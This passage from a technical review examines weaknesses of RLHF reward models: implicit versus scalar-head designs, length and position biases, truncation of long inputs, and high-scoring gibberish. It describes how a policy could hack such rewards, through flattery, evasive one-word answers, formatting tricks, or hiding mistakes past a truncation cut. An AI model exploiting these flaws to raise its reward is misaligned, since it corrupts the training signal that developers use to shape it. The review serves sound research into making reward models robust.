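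Their retraining experiment isolates the effect of data better because it keeps the architecture fixed. They added about 1,000 of the responses they had found to the preference data as rejected examples and retrained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found responses that exploited it. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the ordinary one, although their best performance was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Changing the data alone can therefore make a reward model with a linear head considerably harder to exploit, at least with the kinds of response this search produces.

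## Scoring by log-probability instead of a separate head

Bukharin and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. Work on implicit reward models does the reverse by keeping the data and the language model and removing the head. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

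Here $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose probability has tripled scores 0.11, and one whose probability has halved scores −0.07.

The formula comes from the earlier expression for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the penalty coefficient now written $\beta$ rather than $\tau$. Solving that expression for $r$ gives the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the constant cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on preference pairs by putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so every DPO-trained policy is also a reward model.

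A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward, which is based on log-probability, is a sum over tokens. To compute each token's probability, the model multiplies the hidden state just before that token by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. A scalar head uses the same weight vector for every response and applies it only to the final hidden state.

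### A clean comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with scalar-head models in 35 experiments. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but on other data the scalar head was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Differences in training could explain some of the gap, because the implicit models were trained for two passes over the data, while the scalar-head models were trained for one pass at a learning rate five times higher.

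Razin and colleagues trained the log-probability and separate-head reward models with the same learning rate and number of passes. Both kinds fitted the training pairs equally well, with accuracy above 99.3%. Any gap on new pairs must then come from how the model computes the score and how that computation affects training.

### Does an implicit model have to learn to generate?

One explanation for the gap is that implicit models are trained on a harder task. Raising a response's reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so the implicit model seems to have to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them.

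Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can rank responses correctly even if it rarely generates correct ones. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model answers correctly once in $10^{12}$ tries. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is at most about 22,000, so the trained model could rank every pair correctly and still answer correctly no more than about once in 45 million tries.

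The factor grows quickly with the margin, though. At $\delta = 1$ it is about $10^{43}$, and by the same algebra the odds of a correct answer must rise by at least that factor. A model with such a margin over every possible wrong response would answer correctly almost every time. So a wide margin over all wrong responses can require the ability to generate correct answers, even though accurate ranking alone does not.

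They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The training data had 1,000 graphs with ten vertices, each with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid ordering of the vertices as the rejected one. On 200 new graphs, implicit models built on Pythia 1B ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, while scalar-head models ranked 98.0% correctly. When asked to produce a route for each graph, the implicit models never found a valid one.

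This rules out the need to generate as a general explanation, though it might still contribute in other tasks. The chosen and rejected routes also use the same ten vertex tokens, so the models never encounter unfamiliar wording, which is where Razin and colleagues say the problem arises.

### How one update reaches a reworded answer

Their explanation starts from a single training step. They assume that hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the scalar head or the unembedding matrix. With a scalar head, the gradient given earlier means that a step on one pair changes the score of some other response, with hidden state $\bar h$, by

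$$\Delta r = \eta g\, \bar h \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the prediction error on the training pair. The wording of the other response matters only through $\bar h$.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\Delta r \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{i,j} \rho^{w}_{ij}\, \bar h_i \cdot h^{w}_j - \sum_{i,j} \rho^{l}_{ij}\, \bar h_i \cdot h^{l}_j\Big]$$

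Here $\bar h_i$ is the hidden state just before token $i$ of the other response, and $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are the states just before token $j$ of the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient $\rho_{ij}$ is positive when tokens $i$ and $j$ are the same. It tends to be negative when they differ but could plausibly replace each other, as synonyms can.

Suppose the prompt is "Is 7 prime?" and each answer is a single token. In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. The test pair is "certainly" and "nope", neither of which appears in training.

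Suppose a model with a scalar head has hidden states of $(1, 0)$ after reading "yes", $(-1, 0)$ after "no", $(0.8, 0.6)$ after "certainly" and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ after "nope". Answers with similar meanings have nearby hidden states because the base model learned to represent them that way. If the head starts at zero, then $g = 0.5$, and a step on "yes" and "no" with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the head to $(0.1, 0)$. The head now scores "certainly" at 0.08 and "nope" at −0.08, which is the correct ranking even though it wasn't trained on either answer.

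In the implicit model, all four answers use the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. Suppose this state has length 1, $\beta = 1$, and the four tokens are the whole vocabulary, starting with probability 0.25 each. The same step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.05 and lowers that of "no" by 0.05, but does not change the rows for "certainly" and "nope". After rescaling, "yes" scores 0.049 and "no" scores −0.051, while the two unseen words both score −0.0006 and would stay tied however much more the model trained on "yes" and "no".

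Razin and colleagues' second theorem generalises this example. It assumes fixed hidden states, one-token responses, a small enough learning rate, and training pairs that both kinds of model can rank perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. The scalar head eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that ranks every training pair correctly by a margin of at least 1. In the example, the head would have ranked the test pair incorrectly if the base model had put "certainly" near "no".

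The theorem holds the hidden states fixed, which puts the implicit model at a disadvantage. In normal training, the prompt's hidden state can also move towards the row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". This would also raise the score of "certainly" if its row resembles that of "yes". The gap is therefore probably smaller in practice than in the theorem.

With longer responses, however, an implicit model can score a reworded wrong answer above a reworded right one, rather than tying them. In contexts similar to those in training, raising the probability of a chosen "yes" takes probability away from "certainly", and lowering the probability of a rejected "no" gives probability to "nope".

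### What happened with real paraphrases

Razin and colleagues observed that reversal in a controlled experiment. They trained four small language models, updating all parameters, to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The chosen responses were four short phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". The scalar-head and implicit reward models both ranked these phrases perfectly. On reworded pairs, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the scalar-head models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

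The wording probably made the 2% figure more extreme. Both reworded agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training phrases, while none of the training phrases begins with "I". Training therefore lowered the probability of "My" as an opening word, which directly lowered the scores of the reworded agreements. The model still clearly relied on tokens over meaning, but other paraphrases might have given a figure nearer 50%.

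In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the UltraFeedback test responses. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
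| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
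| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar head does better than the implicit model on every version of UltraFeedback, but the gap is already there before any rewording. Paraphrasing lowers the scalar head's score by 6.5 points and the implicit model's by 6.7. Translation into French lowers them by 10.7 and 3.0, which narrows the gap. Razin and colleagues reply that the ordinary test set is itself a mild change of wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in content but use different tokens. That is plausible, but it means the chat results don't show whether the implicit model does worse because it relies on tokens or because it learns less well in general.

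The maths results fit Razin and colleagues' account better. After training on RewardMATH, implicit models and scalar heads were both about 97% accurate on new RewardMATH pairs, but the implicit models fell almost to chance on RewardBench's maths pairs. However, the two datasets may differ in more than wording. After training on chat data, the order reversed on the same RewardBench maths pairs, with the implicit models at 73.7% and the scalar heads near chance. The implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

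In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a scalar head that averaged the hidden states of the whole response behaved much like the last-token version, so reading intermediate states doesn't explain the gap between the designs. In the same tests, removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. The use of a probability also doesn't explain it, since models that score by the probability of the verdict "Yes" handled paraphrases well too.

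### Replications and repairs

Nikulkov found the same gap on held-out pairs, where implicit models were 6 to 11 points less accurate than scalar heads on the same base models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4% and a scalar-head model of the same size scored 68.0%, but the two had different training data.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) instead attributes DPO's failures to the limited set of reward functions that a given language model can express as log-ratios. This limit can't fully explain Razin and colleagues' results, because their implicit reward models fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. But a model can fit the same pairs by placing the reward on different tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns a weight for each token, found that the top fifth of tokens by weight early in training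 overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the log-ratio but change the training target, which they identify as the problem. The usual loss constrains only the sum of token rewards over a response, so rewards of 1 and 1 fit as well as −3 and 5. They instead train the average reward of the tokens so far to predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct. Nikulkov's TCRM does something similar for scalar heads.

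On ProcessBench, where the format differed from the training data, this method raised average F1 over a DPO-trained implicit model from 27.8 to 39.1 with Qwen3 0.6B and from 42.4 to 45.6 with Qwen3 8B. An explicit reward model scored slightly lower at both sizes (38.2 and 45.3). A log-ratio can perform about as well as a separate head when training suits the way the scores will be used. But Gao and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, and their updates still act on the probabilities of particular tokens, so the weakness that Razin and colleagues describe may remain.

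DPO can lower the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, a problem called likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) presents another fix, which aims to reduce this displacement. It preserved reward accuracy better than two earlier fixes.

### From poor generalisation to reward hacking

An implicit reward model, which scores particular tokens, might reward a policy for using favoured words. But a policy can also exploit a scalar head's ability to generalise. If the head rewards flattery, it will probably reward it in any wording, which gives the policy many ways to find the exploit, whereas an implicit model might reward only the stock phrases from its training data. Razin and colleagues didn't train policies against either kind of model, so their accuracy figures don't show which is easier to hack. They did find wider score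 gaps with scalar heads, which should help a policy learn faster, whether it is improving or exploiting an error.

When the policy's KL penalty uses the same reference model as the log-ratio, the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues describe can't arise, because the reward's upper tail is always light. The trained model's probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses can't exceed 1. At most a share $e^{-t/\beta}$ of those responses can therefore score above $t$, which is under 0.7% for $t = 5\beta$.

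The strength of the KL penalty also matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that a DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward under that penalty. Optimising that reward again with the same reference and coefficient would at best reproduce the DPO policy, including its mistakes. Halving the coefficient would square each response's probability ratio relative to the reference, so a bad response that DPO had made 10 times more probable would become 100 times more probable, before rescaling.

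Lin and colleagues optimised policies with both kinds of reward. In each round, they had a Gemma 2B policy write new responses, used a reward model to label which ones were better, and ran DPO on the results. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scalar head and to 11.1% with the implicit model. The implicit model was the worse reward model and produced a smaller improvement, but it didn't lower the policy's quality, as severe reward hacking would have.

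Gao and colleagues added implicit rewards to GRPO training that already used an automatic check of the final answer. Adding the DPO-trained reward to the check lowered average maths accuracy from 9.8% to 8.8% with Llama 3.2 3B but raised it from 33.5% to 34.3% with Qwen3 8B. Adding their own reward model improved accuracy with all four base models, though by only 0.1 points with Llama 3.2 3B. The check makes hacking harder in all these runs, because a wrong answer loses reward however well the implicit model scores it.

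## Very short, very long and reordered inputs

Scalar heads and implicit reward models both compute scores from hidden states, and the same words can have different hidden states at different positions. A reward model learns from preference pairs that cover a limited range of lengths and arrangements, but a policy can write responses and users can supply prompts outside that range.

### How a Transformer represents position

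Each position in a Transformer computes a query vector, and each position it can attend to supplies a key vector. The larger the dot product of the two, the more attention the key's position gets. A positional encoding adds information about where the tokens are, because without it the dot product is the same whether two tokens are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart.

Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, describe the most popular method, rotary encoding, as a set of fixed-angle rotations. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by $\theta$ per token, its contribution to the dot product between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

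$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R_\phi$ means rotation by the angle $\phi$. The two positions enter only through their difference, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose $q$ and $k$ are both $(1, 0)$ and $\theta$ is 0.1 radians. The contribution is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.54 at 10 tokens and −0.42 at 20 tokens.

The pairs turn at different speeds. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses a base of 10,000. With that base and vectors of 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. The slowest pair turns by at most 27 degrees in a text of 4,096 tokens and 54 degrees in one of 8,192, so a model trained only on the shorter texts would encounter angles absent from its training.

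*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 as rotary models, and Gemma 3 as a hybrid. Most of the recent open reward models start from one of these families and inherit its position encoding.

### Accepted length and trained length

A context limit can mean the longest input a model accepts or the longest it was trained on. NVIDIA requires text for its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward model to stay within 4,096 tokens, although the Llama 3.1 base model accepts about 128,000. Other reward models accept the full 128,000 even if their preference data stopped at 4,000, and they score inputs longer than that without warning. Pretraining may have included longer texts and so covered the rotation angles at those positions, but preference training never corrected the scores at those lengths.

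Suppose a reward model trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens has to score a 5,000-token response to a 600-token prompt. The code that runs the model can cut 1,504 tokens from the start or end of the combined input, or leave it whole.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the right | The prompt and the first 3,496 response tokens | The last 1,504 response tokens |
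| Cut from the left | The last 4,096 response tokens | The prompt and the first 904 response tokens |
| No cut | Everything | Nothing, but the input exceeds the trained length |

Truncating a long input from the right removes the end of the response before the reward model scores it, so a wrong final answer or nonsense there doesn't lower the reward. It also removes the EOS token, so unless the program adds a new one, the score comes from a position the model wasn't trained to score from.

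Truncating an overlong input from the left keeps the EOS token but removes the prompt. A fluent answer to a different question could then score just as well. The policy can also push an early mistake out of the context window by writing more. In best-of-$n$ selection, the reward model would score a short response with the prompt and a long one without it, so the two scores wouldn't be comparable.

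Without truncation, the reward model receives the full input, but its behaviour at that length is untested. Giving every overlong response a fixed low score, as in the EOS trick, would avoid the choice between truncating it and scoring it in full.

### Scoring every one-token response

When responses are only one token long, it's possible to test all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. Many of these tokens are word fragments, emoji, whitespace or pieces of code.

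Two small models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" highest and placed "sonder", an obscure word for the realisation that strangers' lives are as vivid as one's own, near the top. It gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" highest and put mostly code fragments at the bottom, along with "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training influenced the first ranking and helpfulness training the second.

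They also had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, many with names longer than one word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average between models was 0.55, so two models ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. Agreement with a ranking by visitors to a public website was only 0.29, though those visitors aren't a representative sample and saw pictures.

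Pooling can't explain the disagreements over single tokens, because in a one-token response the last hidden state, the average and the maximum are all the same vector. The remaining possible causes are the base model, the data and the head, and the ten models differ in all three. In a regression, similarity in RewardBench rank and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. The coefficient for a shared base model was much smaller than the one for rank similarity (0.05 against 0.69), but Christian and colleagues still take it as a sign that reward models inherit quirks from their base models.

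Word frequency gives some further support. More frequent words scored higher in eight of the ten models, and in five after controlling for how positive the words were. Preference training gives no obvious reason to reward common words, but pretraining does teach a model how common each word is.

These results need caution because preference data rarely contain one-token responses and almost never answer a question like this with a code fragment, so training barely constrained most of the scores. The lowest-ranked responses also matter little for reward hacking, since optimization moves a policy towards the highest-ranked ones. A more realistic weakness is that "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers for both the best thing ever and the worst, so a policy could earn reward by avoiding the question.

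Small additions can greatly change the score of a very short input. In the Gemma-based model, the highest single-token score was about 4.6, while "LIFE." with two stray asterisks in front of it scored 9.4. Asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, so the model may be rewarding formatting, but the full stop or the extra length could also contribute.

### Length bias in ordinary responses

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of their quality. Singhal and colleagues documented it in 2023, and one early remedy subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward. That works well only if each extra token adds the same amount to the score.

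Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, examined how reward model scores change with response length. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained a small network to predict the scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct short responses too little or long ones too much.

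However, the curve doesn't isolate bias. Zhao and colleagues trained the network to maximise the correlation between its predictions and the scores, and the function of length that does this best is the average score at each length. If very short responses are often evasive or incomplete, the curve should rise at first even for a perfect reward model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer more detailed answers.

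They then trained the reward model further with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the fitted curve, updating the two networks in turn. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Base model | Training | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With length penalty | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
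| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | With length penalty | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The chosen response is the longer one in 58% of these pairs, so always picking the longer response would be 58% accurate. When the shorter response was better, the ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than guessing. The penalty closed most of the gap without changing the preference data or the readout. It also raised the length-corrected win rate in best-of-8 selection from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma.

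The training data can explain the length bias, because annotators chose the longer response more often than not. If the architecture were the main cause, similar models should score longer responses higher whatever their training data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with scalar heads on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct solution (171 words), and a version of the correct solution that a language model had lengthened to 477 words. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

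| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The 2023 DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models penalised the longer version. Their developers had curated the preference data to remove the bias towards verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the penalty may be justified, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the long versions and could have introduced mistakes.

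The DeBERTa model differs from the others in both architecture and data, so comparing it with them can't separate the effects of the two. A better comparison is between the newer models here and those Zhao and colleagues trained. All of them are decoder-only models trained to score chosen responses above rejected ones, but Zhao's give longer responses higher scores, while the newer ones give them lower scores. The tests also differ, but the training data seem the most likely reason for the reversal.

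The data seem to set the direction of the bias, but the readout can strengthen or weaken it. With the data and base model fixed, Duan and colleagues' non-negative head greatly weakened the link between length and score.

To make the correction in the last column, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states of verbose and concise solutions, then removed the component along that direction from every hidden state. With a linear head, this gives the same scores as removing the direction from the head's weights, as *HARVE* did for other flaws. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 2 to 19 points in the newer models, while accuracy on concise ones changed by less than one point. A single direction therefore accounts for much of the length penalty in some of these models, though evidently not in Skywork Llama 3.1 8B.

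A model's scores can rise with length on one measure and fall with it on another. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, although the model gave verbose maths responses lower scores. Longer responses may be better on average across such prompts, or they may answer prompts that get higher scores. A policy, however, is affected by score differences between responses to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each maths problem, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the selected response only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

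### Long gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts averaged +17.5, while gibberish found by two separate searches for high-scoring text averaged +33.6 and +43.8. Human readers can recognise the gibberish as meaningless, but it outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of cases for one search and in all 800 cases for the other. A length bonus or penalty would not lead one to expect these scores.

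Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 16-point lead implies that annotators would prefer the gibberish in all but about one in ten million comparisons. The loss puts no upper limit on scores, so training did not rule out such values.

Gibberish in general doesn't score well. Sequences of 2,048 random tokens averaged −3.4, and none beat its corresponding GPT-5 answer. The searches couldn't produce anything longer than these sequences, so length alone can't explain the high scores. Results were similar for a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 8B. The two searches reached +16.9 and +14.8, while GPT-5 answers averaged +8.1 and random tokens averaged −7.9.

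The study cut one set of gibberish to lengths 256 tokens apart and scored each piece with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values until the jump mentioned earlier, from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to above +30 at 2,048. The study concludes that the extreme reward appears only once the text is long enough.

Every cut changes the response's ending as well as its length. The head takes the score from near the end of the response, so the high score could come mostly from the last 256 tokens. The search also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, the full length here, and rewarded only complete ones, so one would expect a high score only at that length even if the model were not particularly sensitive to length.

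Two further tests would help separate these explanations. Removing 256 tokens from the middle would shorten the text but keep its ending, while replacing the last 256 tokens with random ones would keep the length but change the ending. If the score stayed about the same after the first change but fell sharply after the second, the ending would be responsible. Neither test is perfect; for example, removing tokens from the middle also moves the ending closer to the prompt, which changes the angles in rotary encoding.

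A policy in ordinary RLHF would be much less likely to find such text. The searches ran without a KL penalty, which would be large for gibberish because a normal language model gives it a tiny probability. The scores show that a reward model can rank at the top of a benchmark and still make enormous errors on unfamiliar text. They don't identify the cause, since both targets have scalar heads and come from the same series of reward models.

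### Long contexts

An input can also be long because the prompt contains a document, even if the response is a single sentence. The reward model then has to check the response against a passage that may be tens of thousands of tokens away. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Long-RewardBench, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its seven task types include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and judging code. In some tests the model picks the better of two responses, and in others it ranks up to four.

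The labels come from automatic measures, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference summary, so some are probably wrong. Most of the tested models are generative judges, which write a verdict and an explanation. The table shows the models' accuracy on pairs, in per cent, by context length. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
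| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Skywork-Critic Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Con-J Qwen2 7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues write that accuracy falls below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, even for models with 70 billion parameters. They are describing a smaller experiment that tested four judges on questions about one document and on synthetic reasoning problems. In the full benchmark, five of these six judges beat guessing at 4,000 tokens, and the two strongest had their highest accuracy at 128,000. Each length has its own set of pairs, so the longest pairs may be easier.

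A judge that picked responses at random would be right half the time, so judges with accuracy near zero must often have failed to give a usable verdict. Gemma 2 has a context limit of 8,192 tokens, which would explain why it scored zero from 16,000 onwards. Con-J has a limit of 32,000 tokens but was already well below chance at 16,000, so a judge can evidently fail even on inputs that fit within its limit.

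The judges failed on different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of maths pairs but only 37.9% of safety pairs and 37.1% of code pairs. Con-J fell below 50% on every kind of pair except code. Skywork-Critic stayed above 50% on nearly all kinds, but it almost never ranked two, three or four responses correctly, though guessing would succeed 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% of the time. The ranking format probably caused this more than the length did.

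Tang and colleagues describe two common failures in the judges' written output. Some judges ignored the required format or judged the responses without using the context. Others wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict, such as praising one response and then choosing the other. A scalar head can't make a formatting mistake or contradict itself, since it produces only a number. It could still ignore the context, and its output wouldn't reveal this.

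Tang and colleagues tested two scalar-head models only briefly. They report that both were already highly accurate and that long-context training improved them by only about 2 points, compared with 5 to 16 for the generative judges. This might be an advantage of scalar heads, but the models also had different training data.

YaRN can extend a trained model's context limit without further training. It compresses the rotation angles so that a longer text fits into the range the model was trained on. Extending a limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by plain compression would mean dividing every position by four. Neighbouring tokens would then differ by a quarter of the usual angle, which makes nearby positions harder to tell apart. YaRN reduces this problem by compressing mainly the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly.

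Tang and colleagues found that applying YaRN to Con-J improved accuracy on long contexts somewhat but considerably reduced it on the short inputs of RewardBench. Fine-tuning on long texts had the same drawback. At 128,000 tokens, both versions also showed a strong bias related to length. Only YaRN changes the position encoding directly, so the similar drops in short-input accuracy suggest that the encoding isn't the only cause.

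One training method mixes long examples with ordinary short ones, then trains the judge to prefer verdicts that match their explanations. After this training, Con-J's average accuracy on long contexts rose from 30.7% to 58.4%, and its RewardBench accuracy barely changed (84.4% to 84.3%). Qwen3 8B improved from 38.4% to 62.1% on long contexts but fell from 81.5% to 78.1% on RewardBench, with the largest drops on hard chat questions and reasoning.

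*LongRM* and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) both found that training on long contexts can hurt performance on short tasks. In the latter, language models stopped improving on short tasks, or began to get worse, once the training window was 15 to 32 times the length of the average test example. If that carried over to reward models, a developer whose inputs average 500 tokens should expect no benefit on them from a training window beyond roughly 7,500 to 16,000 tokens. But the study didn't test reward models, and it describes the relationship as approximate.

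These weaknesses can affect training. Tang and colleagues generated two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, had a judge pick the better one, and fine-tuned a model on the winners. The model improved when their long-context judge made the picks, but an ordinary short-context judge's picks weren't useful for training. A policy trained with a short-context judge could learn to write plausible summaries without using the document, although Tang and colleagues didn't test for this.

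### The order of options and responses

Reordering an input changes the position of its parts but not its content or length. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around in a list of answers in the prompt and measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer highest. They report that accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 2 to 28%, although their detailed results go as low as 0.8%.

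In the multiple-choice version, the response names the letter of the option, so moving the correct option from A to D also changes the text that the model scores. Fein and colleagues also tested a version that lists the options in a plain sentence and uses the bare answer as the response, so the response stays the same in any order. On maths problems, accuracy still differed between the first and last positions by 37.2 points for the DeBERTa model and 24.3 points for Skywork Llama 3.1 8B. On BigBench, another set of tasks, the Skywork model showed no difference.

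The DeBERTa model favoured the last option and the other four favoured the first. A policy trained against one of those four could raise its reward slightly by choosing whichever option came first when it was unsure. The effect would be easy to miss in a benchmark that shuffles the options, because the gains and losses would mostly cancel out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only causal attention and positional encoding make a Transformer sensitive to token order. DeBERTa doesn't use causal attention, so its preference for the last option must depend on its positional encoding. Training determines how the model uses that positional information, so the encoding isn't necessarily the cause of the preference.

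Wang and colleagues studied generative judges that read two responses and pick one. Their method lets each response attend to the other, and assigns positions by how relevant the responses are to each other instead of by their order. They prove that the verdict is then the same in either order. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Correct response first | Correct response second | Random order | Order removed |
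|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Three of these judges favour the first response, but Qwen1.5 4B favours the second. It belongs to the same family as the 110-billion-parameter judge, so judges with broadly similar architectures can have opposite biases.

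The method removes the bias by construction, but its benefit to accuracy is less certain than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report gains of 7 to 9 points over random order for these four judges. Random order should give an accuracy about halfway between the first two columns, but for both Llama judges it is lower than in either column. With the halfway point as the baseline, the gain is 0.3 points for Llama 3 8B and 3.6 for Llama 3 70B.

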